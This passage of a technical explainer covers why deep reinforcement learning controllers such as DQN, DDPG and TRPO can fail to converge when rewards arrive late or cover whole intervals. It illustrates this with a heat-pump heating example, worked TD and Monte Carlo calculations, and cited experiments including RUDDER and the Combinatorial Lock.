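# Why deep reinforcement learning controllers can fail to converge when rewards arrive long after the actions that caused them

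## How a controller learns from rewards, and what failing to converge means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. Engineers call the program an agent or, when it runs a machine, a controller. It tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks store what the controller has learned. Such controllers have learned to play video games from the screen image and to make simulated robots walk. They also fail fairly often. Failure is more likely, for example, when the reward comes long after the actions that earned it and also depends on things the controller cannot influence.

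A house with a heat pump is a simple example of that setting. Every hour, the controller picks a temperature between 30 and 55 degrees for the water in the radiators. The charge for that hour is the cost of the electricity the heat pump used, plus a penalty if the rooms fell below 19 degrees. The utility calculates this charge, which never exceeds 2 euros an hour, and reports it six hours later. The reward is the negative of the charge. Water at 45 degrees might cost 0.40 euros in a mild hour and 1.20 euros in a freezing one. The weather is an exogenous input, which means that it affects the system or its reward but the controller cannot affect it.

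### States, returns and Q-values

The usual mathematical model for such a problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. In the house, the state might hold the room temperature, the outdoor temperature and the hour of the day. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. A reward is Markov if it, too, depends only on the current state and action. Most of the literature assumes Markov rewards, as Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, although many real goals do not fit. The late heating charge fits only if the state also records charges that have been incurred but have not yet arrived.

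A policy is the controller's rule for choosing actions: it maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. What the controller tries to raise is the return, the discounted sum of rewards from a given step onward:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces a reward's weight for each step it lies in the future. Suppose the setting at 2:00 leads to a charge of 1.20 euros at 8:00. With γ = 0.99, the charge has a weight of 0.99⁶, or about 0.94, and lowers the return from 2:00 by 1.13. With γ = 0.9 it lowers the return by only 0.64, and with γ = 0 it would have no effect. Discounting also limits the total return. At γ = 0.99, an endless run of hours at 0.60 euros gives a return of −60, and an endless run at the maximum of 2 euros gives −200, the lowest return any policy can have.

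A Q-value is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s* and following some policy from then on. Q-values obey a recursive relation, the Bellman equation. For the best possible policy it reads

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

where *s′* is the next state. The value of an action equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the best action next. Engineers who think in costs turn the signs round. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, write the rule with a minimum in place of the maximum, because that is the custom in industrial automation.

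The controller does not know its Q-values and has to estimate them. There are two basic ways to correct an estimate, where α is a small step size:

- Temporal-difference (TD) update: $Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$
- Monte Carlo update: $Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,R_t - Q(s,a)\,]$

Suppose the current estimate is −60, this hour's reward is −1.20, and the best estimate for the next hour is −58. The TD target is −1.20 + 0.99 × (−58) = −58.62, so with α = 0.1 the estimate moves to about −59.86. This correction is available within the hour, but it depends on another estimate, which may be wrong. Updating one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping. A Monte Carlo update can't be made until the run is over, because it uses the observed return. If that return is −66, the estimate moves to −60.6.

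### How DQN, DDPG and TRPO update themselves

DQN, short for deep Q-network, learns Q-values and derives its policy from them. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built it for Atari video games. The network takes in the state and puts out one Q-value per action. The controller then takes the action with the highest value, apart from a share of random actions that keep it exploring; in the Atari runs this share fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. Every transition (state, action, reward, next state) goes into a replay buffer, a store that held the latest million frames. At each step the algorithm draws a random batch of 32 transitions from the buffer and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

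$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

This is the squared TD error. The weights θ⁻ in the target were at first the network's own latest weights. *Reconciling λ-Returns with Experience Replay* (2018) describes a 2015 version that takes them from a target network, a copy that the algorithm refreshes only once every fixed number of steps. DQN bootstraps in every update, after a single step of real reward. Most of its data come from older versions of the policy. Learning about one policy from data that other policies collected is called off-policy learning.

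DQN needs a short list of actions to compare. For the house that is no hardship, since six water temperatures from 30 to 55 degrees would do. For a robot arm with seven joints and three settings per joint the list already has 2,187 entries, as Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) point out in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*. Their algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), uses two networks instead. The actor μ takes in the state and puts out one action, such as 43.7 degrees. The critic Q estimates the value of that action. The critic trains much as DQN does, on random batches from a replay buffer, by reducing

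$$L = \left(Q(s,a) - y\right)^2, \qquad y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \mu'(s'))$$

where Q′ and μ′ are target copies of the critic and the actor. The actor then follows the gradient

$$\nabla_{\theta^\mu} J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}\; \nabla_{\theta^\mu}\mu(s)\right]$$

This step calculates whether the critic's value rises or falls as the water gets hotter, starting from the temperature the actor would pick, and shifts the actor's weights in the direction that raises the value. No reward enters this step directly, so the actor learns only through the critic. At each update, the target copies move a small fraction τ of the way towards the main networks. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), a study of an underwater vehicle that follows pipelines, sets τ to 0.005, so a copy needs about 140 updates to close half the gap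 to a network that isn't changing. In DDPG, the critic bootstraps, and both networks train on old data.

TRPO, or trust region policy optimization, works differently. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, run the current policy for a while and record what happens. For each state and action along the way they add up the discounted rewards that followed, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the Q-value. They then look for new policy weights θ that solve

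$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\, Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big)\right] \le \delta$$

The fraction exceeds 1 when the new policy takes an action more often than the old one did, so maximising the objective favours actions that were followed by high returns. The constraint keeps the new policy close to the old one by limiting D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The robot experiments limited its average to 0.01 per update. The original TRPO collects fresh data with the new policy after each update, so it doesn't learn from old data, and it doesn't bootstrap either. Many later implementations add a learned value network, and some bootstrap with it. Schulman and colleagues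 proved that an idealised form of the method never makes the policy worse, but the practical algorithm only approximates that form.

Policy-gradient methods such as TRPO can also subtract a baseline, often the estimated value of the state, from the return. This reduces noise in the gradient without changing its average.

Four other closely related algorithms appear in the experiments. TD3 and SAC are off-policy actor-critic methods related to DDPG, and A2C is an actor-critic method that learns from its current policy's data. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that PPO is a variant of TRPO that clips the probability ratio or adds a penalty instead of using the hard constraint.

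### Four things that people call delay

The words "delayed reward" cover several situations, and a result about one of them need not hold for another.

The first is an action with a slow physical effect. Warm water that enters a thick concrete floor at 2:00 may not raise the room temperature until 5:00. The reward function can still be prompt, reporting each hour's cost and comfort as they occur, and the controller can still change the outcome, for example by turning the water down at 4:00. Similarly, losing a life in Breakout doesn't lower the score at that moment, but the player loses the chance to score more points later. Schulman and colleagues list this under delayed rewards, though strictly no reward is late. In a related case, action delay, the command itself waits before it takes effect. *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) proves that a problem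 with a fixed action delay becomes an ordinary Markov decision process once the state includes the commands still in the queue.

A reward can also be settled early but reported late. If the charge for electricity the heat pump used between 2:00 and 3:00 arrives at 8:00, nothing the controller does from 3:00 onward can change it. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a thesis, calls this reward collection delay and distinguishes it from delays in observing the state or carrying out the action. According to the thesis, the difficulty is matching the reward to the right transition. By 8:00 the controller has chosen several more settings, so the charge arrives alongside an action that did not contribute to it. Working out how much each earlier action contributed to a reward is the problem of credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023)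 similarly distinguishes outcomes that need further actions, such as opening a door with a key fetched earlier, from outcomes that the agent merely observes late.

If the utility instead bills once a day, one number covers 24 hourly settings, and no hour gets its own charge, even a delayed one. A low bill could come from 24 sensible hours or from 20 excellent hours and four wasteful ones. Giving one reward for a whole interval breaks the Markov condition unless the state includes a running record of the day.

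Finally, a reward may be rare without being delayed. For example, a controller's reward might be zero except in the hour when a pipe freezes, and arrive immediately then. The survey says the literature often confuses this case with delay. When rewards are delayed, actions may affect them constantly but the effect shows up late, whereas nearly all actions have no effect on a rare reward. The survey measures rarity by how much knowing the action, in addition to the state, tells one about the return. If that amount stays below some small number ε on average under every possible policy, the problem is "ε-information sparse".

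Real tasks combine these kinds of delay. The house has two, a charge that arrives late and walls that change temperature slowly, and a daily bill that arrives at the end of the month would add a third.

### Five things that people call not converging

For small problems, convergence means that the controller's value estimates approach a single correct answer. A controller that knows all the transition probabilities and keeps a table with one value per state can achieve this by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation to the whole table. Each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so at γ = 0.99 it takes at most 69 passes to halve the error. Q-learning, the TD rule above applied to a table, also converges if it keeps trying every action in every state and its step size shrinks suitably. Replacing the table with a neural network removes these guarantees, as Lillicrap and colleagues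 acknowledge for DDPG.

With deep networks, convergence is mostly a judgement based on two training curves. One shows the return per episode (a run of fixed length, such as a week of heating), preferably from test episodes without exploration noise, as Lillicrap and colleagues measured it. The other shows the size of the value estimates. In a healthy run, the return rises to a good level and stays there, and the estimates settle near the returns the controller actually obtains. People use "not converging" to describe at least five different departures from this pattern.

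**Unbounded values.** The value estimates grow without limit until the computer can no longer represent them and they become "not a number". On a logarithmic plot, the value curve rises and then stops. The return curve usually collapses along the way, because the controller is ranking its actions by meaningless numbers and so chooses more or less arbitrarily. This is divergence in the textbook sense, and it is the easiest of the five to recognise.

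In **soft divergence**, the estimates exceed any possible return but stay finite and often come back down. The term comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018). The Atari agents in that paper received rewards between −1 and 1 with γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in size, and any estimate beyond 100 counted as soft divergence. Estimates frequently exceeded a million, then typically fell below 100 again. This produces a tall hump in the value curve, which is easy to miss if nobody logs that curve, because the return curve may look normal. For the heating controller, the corresponding limit is 200, so an estimate of −5,000 euros is impossible even in a very cold winter.

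**Oscillating returns** occur when the controller finds a good policy, loses it, and perhaps finds it again, so the return curve rises and falls. Lange and colleagues recall that users of an early neural Q-learning method had to pick out good controllers by hand from a sequence of policies of varying quality. The heating controller's return also drops in a cold week even if its policy has not changed, so a fair test replays the same recorded weather every time. Published curves are often averages over several runs, which can hide oscillations because swings that are out of step can cancel out.

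A controller can **settle on a poor policy**, in which case both curves go flat and the return is low. For example, a heating controller might always choose a setpoint of 55 degrees, which keeps the rooms warm but the bills high, and its behaviour no longer changes. The value estimates may even be correct for that policy, so in the strict sense the controller has converged, but to a poor policy. In the robot experiments of Schulman and colleagues, an older method, the natural policy gradient, never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward, and a robot could score −1 just by standing in balance. Poor exploration need not be the cause. In *The problem with DDPG*, Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) observed runs that stayed stuck on a bad policy while rewarded examples kept arriving in the training data.

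**Learning too slowly to notice.** The return improves, but by less than its ordinary variation, so the curve again looks flat. Suppose the heating controller saves one cent more each day than the day before, while the weather moves the daily bill up and down by about 2 euros. Even if each day's weather were independent of the last, it would take roughly four months of daily bills for the trend to be two standard errors from zero. Someone who stops after six weeks will report a plateau. The return curve alone is not enough to distinguish this case from a controller that has settled for good. The value curve sometimes is, because estimates that keep moving in one direction suggest that learning is still under way. A steady value curve is weaker evidence that learning has stopped, since the estimates for the actions that matter may not have moved yet.

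## One reward at the end of a long chain of actions

In the simplest case of delayed reward, the controller passes through the same states in the same order in every episode and receives a single reward of 1 on the last step. With no discounting, every state in this chain has a true value of 1. The controller has nothing to explore or decide, so if learning is slow, the update rule is the only cause.

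### One-step updates on the chain

Let $V_n$ be the value estimate for the state n steps from the reward, and let all estimates start at zero. The TD update then reads

$$V_n \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,V_n + \alpha\,V_{n-1}, \qquad V_0 = 1$$

where $V_0$ stands for the reward itself. Take a step size α of 0.1. In the first episode only $V_1$ changes, from 0 to 0.1, because every other state has a neighbour whose estimate is still zero. The second episode raises $V_1$ to 0.19 and $V_2$ to 0.01. After the third, the three nearest states stand at 0.271, 0.028 and 0.001. The controller visits state 3 before state 2 and state 2 before state 1, so each update uses the neighbour's estimate from the previous episode, and the effect of the reward moves back by one state per episode.

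An exact formula gives these numbers. Toss a biased coin that succeeds with chance α. After one more toss, there are at least n successes if there were n already and the toss failed, or if there were at least n − 1 and it succeeded. That is the same recursion as the update above, so after k episodes

$$V_n = \Pr\left[\text{at least } n \text{ successes in } k \text{ trials of chance } \alpha\right]$$

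For n = 2 and k = 3 this gives 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, as before. On average it takes n/α tosses to collect n successes, and the estimate passes half its true value at about that point. For a state 100 steps from the reward, with α = 0.1, the estimate develops like this:

| Episodes | Estimate (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 500 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 800 | 0.01 |
| 900 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 |
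| 1,100 | 0.85 |
| 1,200 | 0.98 |

The state's estimated value first becomes nonzero after 100 episodes, but it is too small to store as a 32-bit floating-point number, whose smallest positive value is near 10⁻⁴⁵. After 500 episodes the estimate is still below one ten-billionth. The value curve looks flat until episode 800, and almost all of the learning happens between then and episode 1,200.

Discounting multiplies every figure in the table by γ⁹⁹ but doesn't change the number of episodes needed. A larger step size shortens the wait in proportion, to about 200 episodes at α = 0.5. Updating the states in reverse order after each episode, instead of in the order visited, carries the reward information to every state in the first episode, but at α = 0.1 it only shortens the wait from about 1,000 episodes to about 900. For the heating controller, the wait would be about 60 episodes if a charge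 arrived six hours late. If the only charge came at the end of a 720-hour month, and the month behaved like this chain, the first hour's estimate would take 7,200 months, or 600 years, to reach half its final value.

DQN replays each stored transition many times, so it needs fewer episodes, though not fewer updates. However, the reward's effect can move back at most one step each time the target network is refreshed. With a refresh every 1,000 updates, a 100-step chain needs about 100,000 updates before the reward can affect the estimate for its first state. As Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues point out in *RUDDER* (2018), this can happen much faster if early states share some feature with the states near the reward, because the network generalises between them.

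### Whether the wait is exponential

*RUDDER*, by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, is usually cited for its claim that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its estimates grows exponentially with the number of delay steps. On the chain above, the wait grows only in proportion to n/α. These statements are compatible, but only because the theorem behind the exponential claim proves less than the claim suggests.

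That theorem, A8 in the appendix, assumes a table of values that starts at zero, a step size below 1, and no reward until the end of the episode. In the numbering used here, it shows that the value of state n first changes in episode n at the earliest, by αⁿ times the reward. The chain matches this exactly, since the first entry in the table is 0.1¹⁰⁰. But the theorem doesn't give the number of updates needed to remove the error, and later updates are much larger than the first. In episode 101, the estimate for state 100 is 91 times what it was in episode 100. Because the estimates grow this quickly, the number of episodes needed increases linearly with the length of the chain.

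The wait does grow exponentially with the delay if the step size shrinks as 1/i, where i counts the updates to each state. This schedule makes the estimate a plain average of its targets and meets the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues cite an earlier proof that it is exponentially slow. In the coin example, the chance of success on toss i is now 1/i, so the expected number of successes after k tosses is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which grows like the logarithm of k. Each further step of delay therefore multiplies the wait by about 2.7. Reaching half the true value takes roughly 9,000 episodes with ten steps of delay and roughly 200 million with twenty, compared with 100 and 200 at a constant step size of 0.1.

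The same appendix cites a "superquadratic" learning time for a constant step size and an agent that always follows the same sequence of states. The chain takes n/α episodes of n updates each, or n²/α updates in total, which is roughly similar. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say they are interested in the more general case, where chance or exploration varies the agent's path. For that case, too, the proof covers only the first update and the decay of eligibility traces, a method explained below.

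In their experiments with varying paths, learning time also appears to grow polynomially with the delay. In a task called Trace-Back, an agent on a grid has to move up and then right. It loses 50 points immediately for doing so and receives 150 at the end of the episode, while any other opening earns 50 immediately and nothing later. The remaining moves are random and don't matter. Q-learning with eligibility traces needed an average of 14,720 episodes to solve the task at a delay of 6 steps, 44,017 at 10 and 186,874 at 20. Doubling the delay from 10 to 20 steps roughly quadrupled the time, so the time grows with about the square of the delay. If it had grown exponentially at the rate implied by the first two figures, the third would have been near 700,000. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe their method, which gives the final reward earlier in the episode, as exponentially faster than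 these baselines, but the baselines' times do not show exponential growth.

Their second theorem on this subject, A10, concerns Monte Carlo estimates, which pick up all the randomness between an action and the end of the episode. The variance of the return obeys a recursion of its own:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}[r] + \gamma^2\left(\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(s',a')] + \mathrm{Var}[Q(s',a')]\right)$$

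The first term is noise in the immediate reward. The middle term carries back the noise from all later steps, and the last comes from uncertainty about which state and action will follow. TD avoids the middle term by replacing the return from the rest of the episode with a fixed estimate.

Theorem A10 counts how many states a single source of noise affects. It assumes no discounting, states that record the time step, noise at just one state at step k, and random connections in which a state at step t has on average $c$ predecessors among the $N$ states one step earlier. If the noise reaches $n_t$ states at step t, the expected number one step earlier is

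$$n_{t-1} = N - N\left(1 - \frac{c}{N}\right)^{n_t}$$

With two predecessors per state and 1,000 states per step, one noisy state affects 2 states one step back, about 31 five steps back and about 490 ten steps back. The number then levels off near 800, so the total across all steps grows exponentially at first and later by about 800 per step. This count doesn't measure how noisy each state becomes. A state that leads to the noisy one with a probability of 1% takes on only 1% of its variance. On the simple chain, every state has one predecessor, so the total grows by one per step from the start, and there is no noise to pass on because the reward is certain.

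In practice, a longer delay can slow learning only modestly. In The Choice, another *RUDDER* task, the first action selects one of two branches, later random transitions change the total reward, and the agent receives all of it at the end. Monte Carlo learning took an average of 10,921 episodes at a delay of 10, 22,911 at 20 and 56,945 at 40, so the number of episodes grew somewhat faster than the delay. Q-learning with traces took six to eight times as long.

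### Looking more than one step ahead

On the plain chain, a Monte Carlo update moves every state's estimate towards the observed return of 1 in every episode. After k episodes, all estimates equal 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ, regardless of their distance from the reward. With α = 0.1, they pass one half in the seventh episode. Several methods fall between Monte Carlo and one-step TD.

An n-step return adds up a fixed number of real rewards before it bootstraps. With m for that number, since n already stands for the distance to the reward, it is

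$$G_t^{(m)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{m-1} r_{t+m-1} + \gamma^m V(s_{t+m})$$

Each update now reaches m states ahead. On the chain, the estimate becomes the probability of at least n/m (rounded up) successes in k trials. A ten-step return therefore cuts the wait for state 100 from about 1,000 episodes to about 100.

The λ-return avoids choosing a single m by averaging over all of them, with weights that fall by a factor λ between 0 and 1 for each extra step:

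$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{m-1}G_t^{(m)}$$

Any look-ahead that would run past the end of the episode counts as the full return. Setting λ = 0 gives one-step TD and λ = 1 gives Monte Carlo.

Eligibility traces produce nearly the same updates without waiting for future rewards. Each state carries a number e(s), its trace. At every step the algorithm multiplies all traces by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, and then uses the latest TD error to correct every state at once:

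$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\,e(s)$$

When the reward arrives at the end of the chain, a state visited k steps earlier has a trace of (γλ)ᵏ (Theorem A8, second half). With λ = 0.9 and no discounting, state 100 gets an estimate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the first episode, whereas one-step TD leaves it at zero. After that, each update uses estimates from about ten steps ahead on average, and the estimate for state 100 passes one half after about 105 episodes.

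Eligibility traces are less effective in control problems. Watkins' version of Q-learning with traces resets them to zero whenever the agent takes an exploratory action, because the rewards that follow no longer result from the policy it is learning about. If one action in ten is exploratory, only about 12% of traces last 20 steps.

To show the drawback of the extra speed, we can add a small random reward with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 to every step on the chain. The true values are still 1. All rows below use α = 0.1 and refer to the state 100 steps from the final reward. The third column gives the standard deviation of a single update target when the other estimates are held fixed, and the last column gives the long-run spread of the estimate.

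| Method | Episodes to half the true value | Noise in one target | Noise in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | about 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Ten-step return | about 100 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| λ-return, λ = 0.9 | about 105 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Monte Carlo | 7 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

The noise in a single Monte Carlo return is now as large as the reward. Averaging over episodes reduces it to 0.23, which is tolerable here but would not be if a competing action were worth 0.9. Comparing the methods at equal step sizes favors TD, however. With α lowered to about 0.012, Monte Carlo is as steady as one-step TD at 0.1, and its estimate passes one half after about 58 episodes, still far fewer than 1,000. Bootstrapping has no statistical advantage on a single chain. It gains one when many paths run through the same states, because an estimate then pools the outcomes of all of them, and a state on one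 path can benefit from experience on another.

Policy-gradient methods use the same idea to judge actions. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, that is, how much better it is than what the policy does on average. Generalised advantage estimation, which Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, describe as standard in modern policy-gradient methods, estimates it as a fading sum of TD errors:

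$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The generalized advantage estimate equals the λ-return minus the current value estimate V(s_t). Early in training, when the critic still estimates every state's value as zero, only the last step of the chain has a nonzero TD error. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an action 99 steps earlier receives about 0.2% of that error. The rest of the signal reaches the action only as the critic's value estimates spread backward from the reward, so a critic that learns slowly also slows the actor.

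How far a λ-return can be from the true value depends on how wrong the critic is. If its largest error anywhere is ε, the expected λ-return is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\varepsilon$$

a bound that Li and colleagues use in their own analysis. At γ = 0.99 it comes to 0.99ε for λ = 0, 0.83ε for λ = 0.95, and zero for λ = 1. A setting that looks close to Monte Carlo can therefore still inherit most of a bad critic's error.

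Experiments with neural networks fit this picture when the task has little noise. *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared several multi-step methods in a DQN-style agent on mountain car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Longer look-ahead consistently helped, mostly early in training, and none of the lengths tried was too long. The car's motion and rewards involve no chance, so a long return picks up little noise except from exploratory actions. The result is therefore weak evidence about controllers that face random weather or demand. Refreshing the target network every 2,000 steps instead of every 500 lowered the average return of Tree Backup, which uses that network at every step of its look-ahead, from −194 to −339. Multi-step Q-learning uses it only once per target, and its average return barely changed, from −152 to −161. Apart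 from learning speed, multi-step returns also affect how often values diverge in agents that learn from a replay buffer.

Long returns are harder to learn from when rewards are very noisy. Li and colleagues built a 100-step task, the Fork, in which only the first action affects the final reward and every step adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. With γ = 0.99, the right first action adds about 0.37 to the discounted return, while the noise in that return has a standard deviation of about 66. REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method, learns from full returns and solved the task in about 58% of runs, compared with about 5% for PPO. Li and colleagues attribute PPO's failures to its clipping, which they say stops useful updates when the estimated advantages are this noisy.

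### Early rewards that compete with the late one

A controller that picks the action with the highest value can still choose correctly when its estimate for the right action is only 10⁻¹¹, as long as every alternative is valued at exactly zero. Small estimates become a problem when another action gives an immediate reward, a situation Li and colleagues tested with the Combinatorial Lock.

The lock is a chain of T positions with two actions at each. The correct action moves the agent one position forward and gives no reward, except at the last position, where it gives 1. The other action, a shortcut, ends the episode and gives a reward of γ^(T−p)/2 at position p. This formula makes the discounted return from the start the same wherever the agent takes the shortcut. With γ = 0.99 and T = 15, that return is 0.43, compared with 0.87 for the full path.

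An untrained agent can hardly avoid the shortcut. A critic that starts at zero gives 0.43 for the shortcut and zero for the correct action. Even with exact values, the first correct step is worth very little to an agent that acts at random afterwards, because it pays off only if the next 14 choices are also correct. That happens on average once in 16,384 attempts, so the first correct step has an advantage of only about 0.00003 over the shortcut. A correct step has a large advantage only once the agent already tends to take all the others.

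An agent choosing at random needs about 32,800 episodes to find the full path in a chain of 15 steps (T = 15) and 33.6 million at T = 25. Li and colleagues allowed only 10,000, so they placed one perfect episode in each agent's replay buffer before training so that no agent had to discover the reward. They tested chains of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps, with 20 random seeds for each length. A training run counted as a success if the agent chose the right action with a probability above 0.9 at every position for 200 episodes in a row.

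In the comparison, the success rates of PPO, REINFORCE and eight earlier credit assignment methods, including RUDDER, had all collapsed by T = 15. Only the method Li and colleagues propose kept working beyond T = 10. It replays a recorded episode in a simulator, replacing some of the actions with new samples from the policy. It then divides the resulting changes in return among the actions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. The number of episodes it needed to solve the lock stayed roughly constant as the chain grew, but its performance also declined on the longest chains because random replacements almost always break a long correct path.

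TD can carry a reward back over 15 steps, despite this result. On the plain chain, that takes about 150 episodes at α = 0.1, and the agents had 10,000. But this n/α estimate counts only episodes that reach the reward. Every episode on the plain chain reaches it, while an agent that has learned to take the shortcut rarely does. Li and colleagues had predicted that the shortcut would lock in the policy before credit reached the first position.

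The ablations support the same conclusion. The new method also failed without its special replay scheme, which favours stretches of experience whose actions made a large difference to the return, because ordinary failures diluted the one perfect run. PPO failed even with that scheme. The agents therefore had to keep replaying the success as well as work out what had caused it. The winning method has drawbacks. It needs a simulator that can restart from a recorded state, and in this experiment it simulated 16 extra episodes for every real one, so it was more efficient in real episodes but not in total simulation.

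Arjona-Medina and colleagues divide the learning of a delayed reward into discovering it, keeping the information, and learning to obtain it reliably. Failures at these stages can produce the same flat return curve, but they look different in the training data and value estimates. If the agent has never found the reward, the replay buffer contains no successful episode and the estimates show no sign of the reward, even in the states just before it. Longer returns or better eligibility traces cannot help then, because there is no reward to carry back. If the agent finds the reward but passes credit back too slowly, the estimates are high near the end and fall off towards the start, and the region of high estimates spreads back as training goes on. If that region stops spreading, or shrinks, while the share of successful episodes in the buffer falls, this suggests that the agent is losing a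 success it once had. Where a successful run is available from a human operator or an older controller, adding it to the buffer is a direct test, and if the agent then learns, exploration was the obstacle.

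## Agents paid once for a whole interval of actions

On the plain chain, credit eventually reaches the early states, though slowly. When one reward covers a whole interval of actions, a critic that bootstraps one step at a time may never credit the early actions, however long it trains. The heating controller that receives one bill a day can fail this way because its state at 23:00 does not record the setting at 7:00.

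*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2022) analyses what goes wrong and proposes a different critic. Its examples include traffic lights, where engineers can measure average journey time but not the effect of a single switch, and drug design, where chemists can evaluate only the finished molecule.

### The model and the past-invariance condition

In their model, states change in the usual Markov way and the controller observes them at once. Only the reward is unusual. Time consists of consecutive signal intervals, where interval i starts at step $t_i$ and its length comes from a fixed probability distribution. Let $\tau_i$ stand for all the states and actions in the interval. Its expected reward $r(\tau_i)$ can depend on the whole sequence and arrives at the last step, and every earlier step has a reward of zero. The return from the start is

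$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t_{i+1}-1}\, r(\tau_i)$$

In the simplest case, which Han and colleagues call sum-form, the interval's reward is the sum of hidden per-step rewards. The daily heating bill has this form.

Most of their analysis assumes a condition called past-invariance. Take two possible beginnings of an interval, $b_1$ and $b_2$, of the same length, and two possible endings, $e_1$ and $e_2$, also of the same length. With ∘ meaning "followed by", the condition is

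$$r(b_1 \circ e_1) > r(b_1 \circ e_2) \iff r(b_2 \circ e_1) > r(b_2 \circ e_2)$$

The condition means that if one ending earns more than another after some beginning, it also earns more after every other beginning. Sum-form rewards meet this condition because the beginning adds the same amount to the total for both endings. A reward for choosing two different actions in a row does not meet it, because the better second action is 1 after action 0 but 0 after action 1.

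The condition is meant to let the policy work without memory. Han and colleagues train policies that depend only on the current state and the number of steps since the interval began. The critic may need memory even if the policy doesn't, as a small example shows.

### Two actions and one reward

Suppose an episode has two steps and no discounting. The controller chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives a single reward at the end, equal to the sum of its choices. The first action does not affect the second state. The best policy is to choose 1 both times, for a return of 2, and it needs no memory.

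Now train a one-step critic on stored episodes. Let p be the share of stored first actions that were 1, and assume for now that the second action was chosen independently of the first. The critic cannot tell which first action came before, so its estimate for the second action averages over both:

$$Q(s_2, a_2) = a_2 + p$$

The first step has no reward of its own, so its target is the highest estimate at the second step, which is 1 + p for either first action.

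| Estimate | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second action 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 after a first 1, 1 after a first 0 |
| Second action 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 after a first 1, 0 after a first 0 |
| First action 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| First action 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1 |

The controller learns the second action correctly, since 1 beats 0 by exactly 1. The first action earns no credit. Both choices for it have the value 1.5, and more data only makes the critic's estimates of these equal values more precise. If p rises to 0.9, every estimate rises by 0.4 although the environment has not changed.

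In a neural network, small approximation errors will break the tie. If they favour a first action of 0, p falls, all the estimates fall with it, and nothing pushes the policy back. The return can therefore drift anywhere between 1 and 2. On a training curve, this could look like oscillation or a poor plateau, depending on how fast the errors change.

Monte Carlo returns fix the problem. The average return is 1 + q for episodes that start with action 1 and q for episodes that start with action 0, where q is the share of second actions that were 1. This gives the correct difference of 1. Adding the first action to the second state also works. The critic then learns four separate values (0, 1, 1 and 2) for the second step, and passes back a value of 2 if the first action was 1, or a value of 1 if it was 0.

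A λ-return mixes the one-step target with the full return, so it gives the first action an advantage of λ instead of 1. At λ = 0.95 this reduction is small over two steps, but over a 20-step interval whose states record nothing about earlier actions, the first action would keep 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, of its advantage. The original TRPO avoids this reduction because it uses full returns, while DQN, DDPG, TD3 and SAC are fully subject to it in their usual one-step form.

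### Three faults in an ordinary critic

Han and colleagues describe three faults in a TD3 critic trained on such rewards, and note that SAC has similar ones.

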